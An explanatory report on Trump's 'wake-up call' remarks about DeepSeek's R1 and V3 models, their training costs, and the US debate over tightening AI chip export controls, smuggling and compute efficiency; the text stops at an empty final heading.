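# Trump's "wake-up call" remarks on DeepSeek and the case for tighter chip controls

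## What did Trump say about DeepSeek, and what was he responding to?

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek in 2023. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best then offered by the American company OpenAI, and reports spread that the training had cost less than $6 million. US technology shares fell sharply on 27 January. That evening President Donald Trump, one week into his second term, told a gathering of House Republicans that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also said that cheaper AI was a good thing.

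Trump's remarks added to a debate over US chip controls, which he had not mentioned. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Some politicians and analysts took DeepSeek's success as a reason to tighten these controls, while others thought the controls had failed or had even helped DeepSeek. Much of that dispute depends on what DeepSeek had built, which chips it had used and how much it had spent.

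### V3 and R1

Press accounts often conflated two DeepSeek models. V3, released in December 2024, is a general-purpose language model that answers questions directly. R1, released on 20 January 2025, is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of steps before it answers. DeepSeek built R1 by further training the base version of V3.

V3, the low-cost model in the story, has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word), according to DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). This "mixture of experts" design saves a lot of computing by sending each token to a few specialised parts of the network and leaving the rest idle. DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format instead of a 16-bit one, which in theory doubles the speed. The mixture-of-experts idea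 predates V3. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it through a Google translation system of 2020 and the Mixtral model of January 2024, the same month DeepSeek published its own version.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the further training that made R1 new. In a first experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave its V3 base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model attempted each problem 16 times. A simple rule scored each attempt for correctness and format, and training favoured the attempts that scored above their group's average. DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of reasoning. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with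 Chinese. So for R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added further rounds of training for general usefulness and safety.

In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, a mathematics exam, against 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 39.2% for DeepSeek's V3. R1 trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). The description "on par with o1" was fair for mathematics and competitive programming, but less fair for general knowledge. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1 and use it under a permissive licence, which OpenAI did not do with o1.

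### The $5.576 million figure

The famous cost figure belongs to V3, and the sum behind it is simple. DeepSeek counted GPU hours, meaning one chip running for one hour, on Nvidia's H800:

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
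| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. On that many chips, 2.664 million GPU hours takes about 54 days, which is consistent with the company's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

As DeepSeek pointed out in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the total covers only the final training run, priced at an assumed rental rate, and excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. In addition, V3's post-training relied on reasoning produced by a model of the R1 series. The figure is best read as the cost of repeating the run for someone who already knows exactly what to do. Comparing it with the $100 million or more that some American models reportedly cost means little unless the American figure covers the same item.

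DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 in January 2025. The company put the additional training at about $294,000, on top of the cost of V3, when the journal *Nature* published the R1 paper that September. In January, few people distinguished between the two models. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, a Fortune article of 28 January, gave R1 V3's release date and price, though he warned that the price excluded research and experimentation.

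### Why the market fell

The V3 figure had been public for a month before investors reacted to it. They probably reacted when they did because DeepSeek was getting more attention. R1 had appeared, and by the night of Sunday 26 January DeepSeek's app had climbed to first place in Apple's app store. On Monday Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost nearly 17% of its value. NTD's *Trump Says China's DeepSeek a 'Wake-Up Call' for US Tech Companies* (2025) put the loss at $589 billion, a one-day record for any company. The chipmaker Broadcom fell by more than 17% and Vertiv, which equips data centres, by almost 29%. US stocks as a whole lost more than $1 trillion, by Meyer's account.

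According to Axios's *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025), the sell-off reflected the idea that leading models might need fewer advanced chips than previously assumed. Nvidia disputed this in a statement published by Fortune (2025). The company praised DeepSeek's work, said the computing power behind it complied fully with export controls, and noted that running such models for users still takes large numbers of Nvidia chips. One day's trading could not settle whether cheaper AI lowers spending on chips.

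### The chip controls on 27 January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency behind the controls, issued its first broad rules on AI chips in October 2022. They required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both its computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The second limit matters because large models are trained on hundreds or thousands of chips that must constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's H100, its best chip at the time, exceeded both limits.

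Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed about as fast as the H100 for AI purposes but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. It therefore fell outside the rules, and Nvidia could sell it in China. DeepSeek trained V3 on this chip. Its engineers found that training would normally spend roughly as much time on communication as on computation, so they wrote a scheduling method to run the two at the same time. The H800 was not the only source of this difficulty, because some of the data passed between servers, over network links that the American rule had not slowed.

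In October 2023 BIS closed the gap by replacing the data-exchange test with limits on total computing performance and on performance relative to chip size, which blocked sales of the H800 to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but more and faster memory. That makes it poor for training but rather good for inference, the running of a finished model. The H20 was still on sale in China on the day of Trump's speech.

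| Nvidia chip | Main features | Position in China on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Fast computing, fast links between chips | Off limits since October 2022 |
| H800 | H100-class computing, slower links | Legal until October 2023, then off limits |
| H20 | Much slower computing, large and fast memory | On sale |
| H200 | H100-class computing with more memory | Off limits |

President Joe Biden's administration introduced two more measures in its last weeks. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data. The restriction was aimed at Chinese chipmakers, which need this memory to build rivals to Nvidia's products. It did not cover memory already packaged inside a chip such as the H20. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips most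 countries could buy, partly to stop the chips from reaching China through third countries. Close US allies were exempt from the caps. Companies did not have to comply until May, and on 27 January it was still unclear whether the new president would keep the rule.

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Meyer that the chip controls had so far cut Chinese training capacity by only 10% to 15%. He expected them to need another year or two to take full effect.

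### The speech in Miami

Trump spoke at his golf resort in Miami late on Monday afternoon, a little over an hour after the markets closed. The official text, the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), runs to twenty pages, mostly on immigration, taxes, tariffs and the election, with part of one page on DeepSeek. Just after praising his own decision to revoke Biden's AI regulations, Trump said he had been reading about Chinese companies, "one in particular", with a faster and much less expensive method.

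Trump first called a cheaper method "a positive" because American companies would use it too, spending less and, "hopefully", getting the same result. He then made the remark that drew the headlines, saying DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He added that the United States had the best scientists in the world, that Chinese leaders had told him so, and that "we're always first" with ideas. After returning to the savings, he closed by promising to "unleash our tech companies" and dominate the future.

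Trump's two claims treat DeepSeek differently. One treats it as a rival to beat, and the other as something like a free supplier whose discovery will benefit anyone able to copy it. Both claims can hold if American companies adopt the method at least as well as Chinese ones, which was plausible because DeepSeek had published its models and long papers on how it made them. But the claim about savings assumes that companies would spend less to get the same result. Trump did not consider that they could equally well spend the same amount to get a better one.

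Trump said the cheaper method was good news "if it's fact and if it's true", but that "nobody really knows if it is". His caution was reasonable, because DeepSeek was the only source for the cost and the figure covered one training run. Most reports of the speech gave this caution less space than the "wake-up call" remark.

Trump did not mention export controls in the speech. He addressed the wake-up call to industry, and the only job he gave the government was to get out of industry's way. Earlier in the speech, he proposed tariffs on chips, saying that Taiwan had "about 98 percent of the chip business" and that a tax of 25, 50 or even 100 percent would bring the factories back. Such a tariff would apply to chips entering the United States, whereas export controls apply to chips leaving for China. The tariff could even hurt American AI. Robert Trager, codirector of the Oxford Martin AI Governance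 Initiative, told Meyer that a 100% tariff would make US data centres much more expensive to build. Trager nevertheless expected the White House to keep the controls on the most powerful chips, and nothing in the speech contradicts this.

Reporters questioned Trump again on the flight back to Washington that night. Asked about the fall in share prices, he repeated that reaching "the same end result" for less was good for the country, according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2025). He predicted that other companies would announce something better as soon as the following week. When asked whether he was concerned about Chinese dominance in AI, he said, "No, we're going to dominate. We'll dominate everything."

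### What his allies and officials said

Other Republicans sounded less relaxed than Trump. At the same Republican retreat, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called China "a terrible trading partner" that steals American intellectual property and was now trying to get ahead in AI. NTD quoted him describing this as a serious threat to the economy and to security "in every way". Johnson left the matter to the president without proposing a remedy. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called for stronger export controls. Other lawmakers and Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, also took up the idea that week.

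Over the weekend, before Trump used the phrase, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, had called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" in a post that urged the country both to innovate faster and to tighten the chip controls. Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* reported Wang's post together with one by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks wrote that R1 showed the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies without any thought of whether China would do the same. Meyer objected that China had adopted extensive safety rules for its own AI companies.

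The next day, in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks estimated the American lead at three to six months, noting that o1 had come out about four months before R1. He agreed with Trump that US companies would adopt DeepSeek's efficiencies, but said there were "still great advantages to having a lot of chips" and that data centres remained essential. Trump had instead emphasised spending less. Sacks's view of chips is close to the premise behind chip controls, although he used it to defend building more at home. He also said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation, and expected American companies to take steps against it.

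The first question at White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt's first briefing, on 28 January, was whether the president saw anything "fishy" in DeepSeek's origins or cost. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karoline Leavitt* (2025), she repeated Trump's "wake-up call" remark and said that the Biden administration had "sat on their hands" while China developed its AI. She cited the repeal of regulations and the appointment of Sacks as evidence that Trump was acting. Her charge against Biden is hard to reconcile with the export rules of 2022 to 2025, and Axios made the same point in its report. Leavitt also said that the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence policy, was "looking into" the security implications, and she promised an update.

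Trump gave his own answer on 7 February, in the Oval Office beside the Japanese prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba. A reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a national security threat. "No, I think it's happening", Trump replied, according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of Japan* (2025). He turned at once to price, saying the country would benefit "if it's correct what's going on now", because AI would be a lot less expensive than people had thought. He called this "a very good development, not a bad development". He did not mention the council's review. The Internet Governance Project (2025) quoted the answer without the "if" and welcomed it as forthright and pragmatic, and as a signal of the new administration's AI policy.

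## Why did critics say R1 showed a need for tighter chip controls?

While Trump talked about competition and savings, others in Washington took DeepSeek's success as a warning about the chip controls. Within about a week of the Miami speech, his nominee for commerce secretary, the leaders of a House committee and two senators from opposite parties had asked for stricter rules or enforcement. Some blamed a loophole that had let Nvidia sell H800s to China until October 2023. Others thought the controls needed more time, objected that the H20 was still on sale, or believed that smugglers were supplying China through third countries. These arguments rest on different facts, so evidence for one may not support another.

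### Who asked for what

At his Senate confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, said DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia's chips and found ways around the controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025). He said China was welcome to compete but should "stop using our tools to compete with us". The Washington Times (2025) quoted a harsher passage: "They stole things, they broke in". Lutnick did not distinguish between lawful purchases, evasion of the controls and theft of intellectual property, and he thought export controls needed to be backed by tariffs.

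On the same day, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025), Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Michael Waltz, Trump's national security adviser. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Lutnick on 3 February in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

Two pieces from outside government set out the reasoning more fully. Lennart Heim, who researches compute governance (influencing who can develop advanced AI by regulating access to computing power), posted an analysis on 25 January. The newsletter ChinaTalk republished it under his name and Sihao Huang's, and the two supplied much of the material the lawmakers later used. A few days later, Dario Amodei published the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and would gain from rules that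 held Chinese developers back, but he had argued for stronger controls some weeks before R1 became famous.

| | On the H20 | On smuggling and third countries | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick | No specific request | Rigorous enforcement | Tariffs to back the controls |
| Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi | Consider controlling it and other inference chips | Strict licensing for countries such as Singapore, unless they crack down | Keep Chinese AI out of most federal purchasing |
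| Warren and Hawley | Restrict it and its equivalents | Strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule; make sellers check who their customers are | Blacklist the Chinese memory maker CXMT |
| Heim and Huang | Address its continued sale | Use the Diffusion Rule to plug gaps | Prepare society for AI that spreads anyway |
| Amodei | Ban it | Enforce the controls well and close loopholes faster | None |

### The H800 loophole

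Warren and Hawley focused mainly on the H800, which the 2022 rules had allowed. The senators accused Nvidia and other chipmakers of lobbying to delay a fix for more than a year while Chinese companies stockpiled chips. Without the delay, they wrote, DeepSeek "would likely not have been able to train R1 as effectively". The H800 was actually on the market for less time, nearly seven months, before the government blocked it, according to *The H20 Problem* from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

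DeepSeek's own account of how it trained V3 supports the core of this argument. Heim and Huang added that the H800 performed much like the H100 for DeepSeek's work, so they dated real restrictions on AI chips from October 2023, not October 2022.

It is less clear that a tighter rule in 2022 would have stopped DeepSeek. Liang's hedge fund High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100, by mid-2022, when no American rule prevented it, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which relied on a Financial Times report. An A100 does 16-bit arithmetic at roughly a third of the H800's speed, so 10,000 of them can do about as much of it as 3,000 H800s. A100s also lack the 8-bit format that sped up V3's training. A similar training run on them would probably have been slower and more awkward, but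 still possible.

In a January 2026 letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Moolenaar told Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, that Nvidia's records showed its staff had also helped DeepSeek train much more efficiently. In one internal document, Nvidia boasted of V3's small total of H800 hours, but DeepSeek had published the same figure, so Nvidia may have copied it and the document only weakly confirms it. Moolenaar did not allege that the help was illegal, and he wrote that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time and looked like an ordinary commercial customer. The letter still shows a weakness in rules based on a chip's specifications, because good engineering can recover some of the performance that the rules take away. Moolenaar concluded that the Commerce Department should strictly enforce its new rule on H200 sales, even if that ended the sales.

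### The time lag

Export controls block new purchases but don't remove the chips a buyer already has, so in January 2025 Heim and Huang thought it was too early to call the controls ineffective. Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building sites for hundreds of thousands. They argued that the real test would come when the Chinese data centres needed to be expanded or replaced.

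Liang Wenfeng seemed to agree that chips were the difficulty. "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips", he said in an interview that ChinaTalk published in November 2024. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed twice the computing power to reach the same results, and that getting less out of their training data doubled this to four times. Heim and Huang called this a fourfold "compute disadvantage", which is a little misleading because Liang meant that Chinese developers needed more computing power, not that they had less. Less efficient methods make a chip shortage worse, but they are a separate problem, and DeepSeek probably narrowed the efficiency gap with V3, a month after the interview was published.

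Amodei, by contrast, wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies. He guessed that its reported stock of chips was within a factor of two or three of theirs, and expected that gap to widen greatly with the next generation of data centres. The controls were already hurting DeepSeek before R1 if Liang was right, but had hardly begun to if Amodei was. Both views are compatible with a time lag, but only Liang's gives direct evidence that the controls had any effect on the company.

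DeepSeek's April 2026 models come closest to the test Heim and Huang had in mind. Will DePue examined them in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published that November. A model's weights begin as random numbers, and different chips generate and arrange those numbers slightly differently. DePue looked for traces of the starting values in the published weights, then searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. V3 matched Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Two versions of its successor, V4, matched Blackwell, the next generation, which needs a US licence for export to China. DePue found no report of such a licence. His method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

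So DeepSeek was apparently able to upgrade its chips. The fingerprint shows which chips generated the starting weights, and DePue inferred that the same kind of chip did the training. It cannot show where those chips were or whether anyone broke the law. He also estimated that the larger V4 model needed about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips (range 750 to 6,000) for two to three months. Heim and Huang had predicted serious harm to Chinese developers if the next models required 100,000 chips for training. DePue's estimate for DeepSeek's final run is far below that number, so the prediction remains largely untested.

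### The H20 and inference

R1 gave critics a better reason to worry about the H20 than V3 had. The H20 is well suited to inference, and reasoning models need more of it. They use more computing for each answer, and their training involves repeated attempts at each problem, which are also a form of inference. Heim and Huang noted that even before reasoning models, AI companies typically used 60% to 80% of their compute for deployment. Heim and Huang wanted Washington to follow its December 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory by addressing the H20 as well.

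Warren and Hawley argued that China's access to such chips would also determine how fast it could deploy AI in its military and surveillance agencies. Heim and Huang thought a chip shortage could seriously obstruct mass surveillance, which requires running a model at enormous scale, but would matter less for an application with a single user.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi got an important fact wrong when they told Waltz that DeepSeek's model "made extensive use of Nvidia's H20 chip", citing Heim's post. Heim and Huang had written that DeepSeek trained on H800s, and discussed the H20 as a chip China could still buy. In their next paragraph, the two congressmen made the same claim about the H800, citing the V3 report, which does name that chip. The Institute for Progress also counted H20s among the chips behind V3 and R1.

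The mistake made the H20 look like the cause of DeepSeek's success. The case for restricting the chip did not depend on this, because it was about what Chinese companies could do next. FDD's *China Select Committee Probes Ties Between Nvidia, DeepSeek, and China's Military* (2025) recorded that the Commerce Department restricted the chip on 15 April 2025. The administration later changed this policy.

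### DeepSeek's chips and the charge of smuggling

Warren and Hawley wrote that the industry had shipped tens of thousands of restricted chips to brokers in Singapore and elsewhere, who smuggled them into China. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi pointed out that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue even though most of the goods went to users in other countries. That share is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the goods went to China. In February 2025, Singapore arrested three people over advanced Nvidia chips they had allegedly sold to DeepSeek, according to FDD's account of a Reuters report.

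Whether DeepSeek needed smugglers depends on which chips it had:

| Chip | How DeepSeek could have obtained it | Argument it would support |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Lawfully, before the 2022 rules | Time lag |
| H800 | Lawfully, until October 2023 | Loophole |
| H20 | Lawfully, until April 2025 | Inference |
| H100 | Only by smuggling or illicit resale | Smuggling |

In January 2025, claims that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips differed on which chips they were. Heim and Huang described a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s. Amodei had spoken in interviews of 50,000 H100s, but corrected himself in his essay, writing that the research firm SemiAnalysis had reported a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s totaling 50,000. DeepSeek would have evaded export controls on a huge scale if all the chips were H100s, but might have broken no rule if they were all H800s, as Nvidia maintained.

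The House Select Committee on China raised the number to 60,000 chips in April 2025. Its announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), listed this under illicit procurement but said only that the chips "may have been obtained" by circumventing the controls. According to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, the estimate again came from SemiAnalysis and included A100s. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s would account for the whole increase from the earlier 50,000, so the higher number was probably not based on new evidence. The committee did ask Nvidia about its customers in 11 Asian countries, Claims Journal (2025) reported. By January 2026, Moolenaar was writing without qualification that DeepSeek ran on restricted chips.

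DePue's method cannot show whether V3 was trained on H100s or H800s, because both chips leave the same fingerprint. Smuggled H100s may have contributed to DeepSeek's experiments, but nobody has publicly shown that V3 or R1 depended on them.

### Could anyone smuggle a million chips?

Amodei was not very worried that some H100s might be smuggled. He argued that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He expected the most powerful AI systems to need millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and thought smuggling could not supply that many. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but hiding $10 billion is hard, and a million chips might be physically difficult to move.

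SemiAnalysis's recent figures cast doubt on that view. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. This excludes the chips Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, as *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) had explained in November. At one kilowatt per chip, 1.5 gigawatts is 1.5 million chips, the upper figure in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. But one kilowatt covers little beyond the chip itself, and if each chip's share of servers, networking and cooling brings the total to between 1.5 and 2 kilowatts, the number falls to between 750,000 and one million. Either way, it is close to the quantity that Amodei thought hard to smuggle.

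The full estimate of 1.5 gigawatts comes from SemiAnalysis's commercial data, but part of the evidence is public. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. Many ordinary servers also cross the border legally. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which Nanos and colleagues regard as the price of AI hardware. They count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips. The trade statistics support the claim that smuggling is happening on a very large scale, but they don't establish the full estimate.

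Other cases support the same argument. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reviews the record of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China, allegedly helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 Bloomberg traced a rack of restricted Blackwell chips to a Chinese data centre linked to Huang.

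Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, said the company had "counted every one". For years he had said there was no evidence of chip smuggling. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he testified that he now believed it was taking place, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He still insisted that Nvidia had followed the rules, Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

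Amodei was partly right about concealment, since $11 billion of trade appeared in public statistics, but this did not stop the shipments.

### Failure, success and the same remedy

Warren, Hawley and Amodei all wanted tighter chip controls, but they disagreed about whether the existing ones had failed. Warren and Hawley declared it "beyond dispute" that "DeepSeek is an export control failure", because they thought DeepSeek should never have obtained the chips it trained on. Amodei looked at much the same facts and wrote that the controls were "actually working and adapting", because he judged them by whether they kept China from getting millions of chips. In a later letter from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar combined the two positions, calling Trump's controls "highly effective" while also describing China's "increasingly desperate illicit procurement".

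This position is coherent, because chip controls can slow Chinese developers and still need stronger enforcement. But if the controls' success and failure both count as reasons to tighten them, then DeepSeek's record doesn't really support the policy. The policy has to rest on the beliefs that a shortage of advanced chips holds Chinese developers back and that stricter rules would worsen the shortage at a tolerable cost.

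Evidence could count against either belief. The first would be weakened if Chinese companies kept level with the best American models for years on a small fraction of the compute, or on chips made in China. There are hints of the latter. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the weights, but one model is far from enough evidence. The second belief would be weakened if repeated tightening left the flow of chips unchanged. The evidence on this is harder to interpret. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Better enforcement could therefore remove a great deal of that compute, but four years of controls have plainly not done so.

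In his essay, Amodei took DeepSeek's mixed collection of chips as a sign that the controls worked, because otherwise the company would probably have had "a full fleet of top-of-the-line H100's". By that standard, the evidence linking V4 to Blackwell chips counts against the controls. But it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone smuggled chips to DeepSeek. A Chinese company can generally rent restricted chips in a foreign data centre legally, provided that neither the owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. If DeepSeek did that, customs officers could not have stopped it, and only a new rule on remote access would have helped.

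## Does cheaper AI make chip controls matter less?

Falling AI costs could weaken the case for chip controls. If a few thousand chips can eventually do what once took a hundred thousand, keeping a hundred thousand out of China achieves less. In Miami, Trump said he expected companies to spend less for the same result, but Data Center Dynamics noted that he did not mention Stargate, the data-centre venture for which he had announced hundreds of billions of dollars a week earlier.

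### What companies do with the savings

In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argued that companies put such savings into better models, and often raise their budgets too, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Developers keep finding what he called compute multipliers, improvements that give the same result for less compute. A 2x multiplier cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. A company that had planned to spend $10 million could then keep the other $5 million, as Trump expected, but Amodei thought it would spend the money on a model that solves more tasks.

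He also denied that V3 was unusually cheap for its performance. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should have cost a quarter as much. V3 was weaker than those models, roughly as if it had used half the compute, so it should have cost an eighth as much. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model he compared with V3. If that means $45 million, an eighth of it is almost exactly DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million.

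Estimates from the research group Epoch AI suggest that Amodei slightly understated DeepSeek's achievement. Epoch estimates that Anthropic used about eight times as much compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as DeepSeek did for V3. But on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, a March 2025 update of V3 scores 136.5 and the June 2024 version of Sonnet scores 130.0. If V3 was no weaker than Sonnet, the usual trend explains a factor of about four of the eightfold difference in compute, and DeepSeek did about twice as well as the trend. This is uncertain, because Epoch labels its compute estimate for Sonnet speculative and DeepSeek had three more months to improve V3.

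Amodei was less impressed by R1. Training models to reason was new, and he thought a company could get huge gains by spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000. Several developers could therefore build a good reasoning model if they already had a strong base model. DeepSeek later reported spending $294,000 on R1's additional training, about 5% of V3's cost, which fits his account well. He expected this period to end quickly as companies raised their spending on reasoning to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. He thought the most capable systems would still need millions of chips.

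Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a related argument on the day of Trump's speech. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, in a post that Fortune (2025) reported. The economist William Stanley Jevons had observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper power. Nadella expected the use of AI to "skyrocket" in the same way. Whether total computing also rises depends on how much demand grows. If each answer takes half as much computing, the total rises by half when people ask for three times as many answers, but falls by a quarter when they ask for only one and a half times as many. Nadella also had a commercial interest in the argument, since Microsoft sells AI services and its shares had just dropped.

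So far, spending has risen much as Amodei and Nadella expected. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put total AI investment at $581.7 billion and private investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The previous year's edition reported $252.3 billion and $109.1 billion. These totals measure money going into companies, not chip purchases, but training runs have grown too. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about three times as much compute for GPT-5 in 2025 as for GPT-4 in 2023.

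DeepSeek also sought better results. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, the company attributed the model's narrower knowledge to having used less training compute than its leading rivals, and said it planned to use more. If Will DePue's estimate is right, DeepSeek then trained the larger V4 model for longer than V3, on about as many chips but much faster ones.

### Catching up without closing the gap

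Falling costs help both the leader and its pursuers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separated the two consequences. In their model, an investment *i* buys a number of computing operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, developers need less money to reach a given level of performance (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Developers who keep spending the same amount get a better model (the performance effect).

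On Amodei's scale, every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a 2x multiplier, which acts like doubling the budget, adds about 6 points (20 × log₁₀ 2).

| | Firm spending $10 million | Firm spending $100 million | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Both firms get a 2x multiplier | 46% | 66% | 20 points |
| Only the weaker firm gets it | 46% | 60% | 14 points |

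Suppose a model becomes useful for some kind of cyberattack once it can solve 45% of the tasks. Before the improvement, reaching that level costs about $18 million, which the weaker firm cannot afford. Afterwards it costs $9 million, so the weaker firm passes the threshold without gaining on its rival.

Suppose chip controls halve the weaker firm's compute. Its score falls by 6 points and its rival's lead grows to 26. Another 2x multiplier would restore the firm's old score, which would take about six months at Amodei's rate of fourfold a year. So controls can preserve or widen a lead while they last, but they only delay China in reaching any given capability.

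How much a lead in AI helps depends on the threat. Pilz and colleagues noted that in direct contests, such as financial trading, even a small advantage can bring large rewards. The leader could also use its stronger model for defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. In biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that a better model offers little protection. Heim and Huang applied the same reasoning to DeepSeek. They thought controls "buy valuable time" but AI capabilities would spread anyway, so governments should use the time to build defences.

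The lead stays constant only under the simplifying assumptions that Pilz and colleagues start with: budgets do not change, everyone gets the same improvements, and developers have only the capabilities they train themselves. In practice, leaders have increased their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap. They also tend to keep their best methods secret. DeepSeek published many of its own, so American companies could adopt them while sharing few of theirs. But developers who are behind catch up wherever extra compute stops improving performance, and they can also build on models that someone else has trained.

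### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

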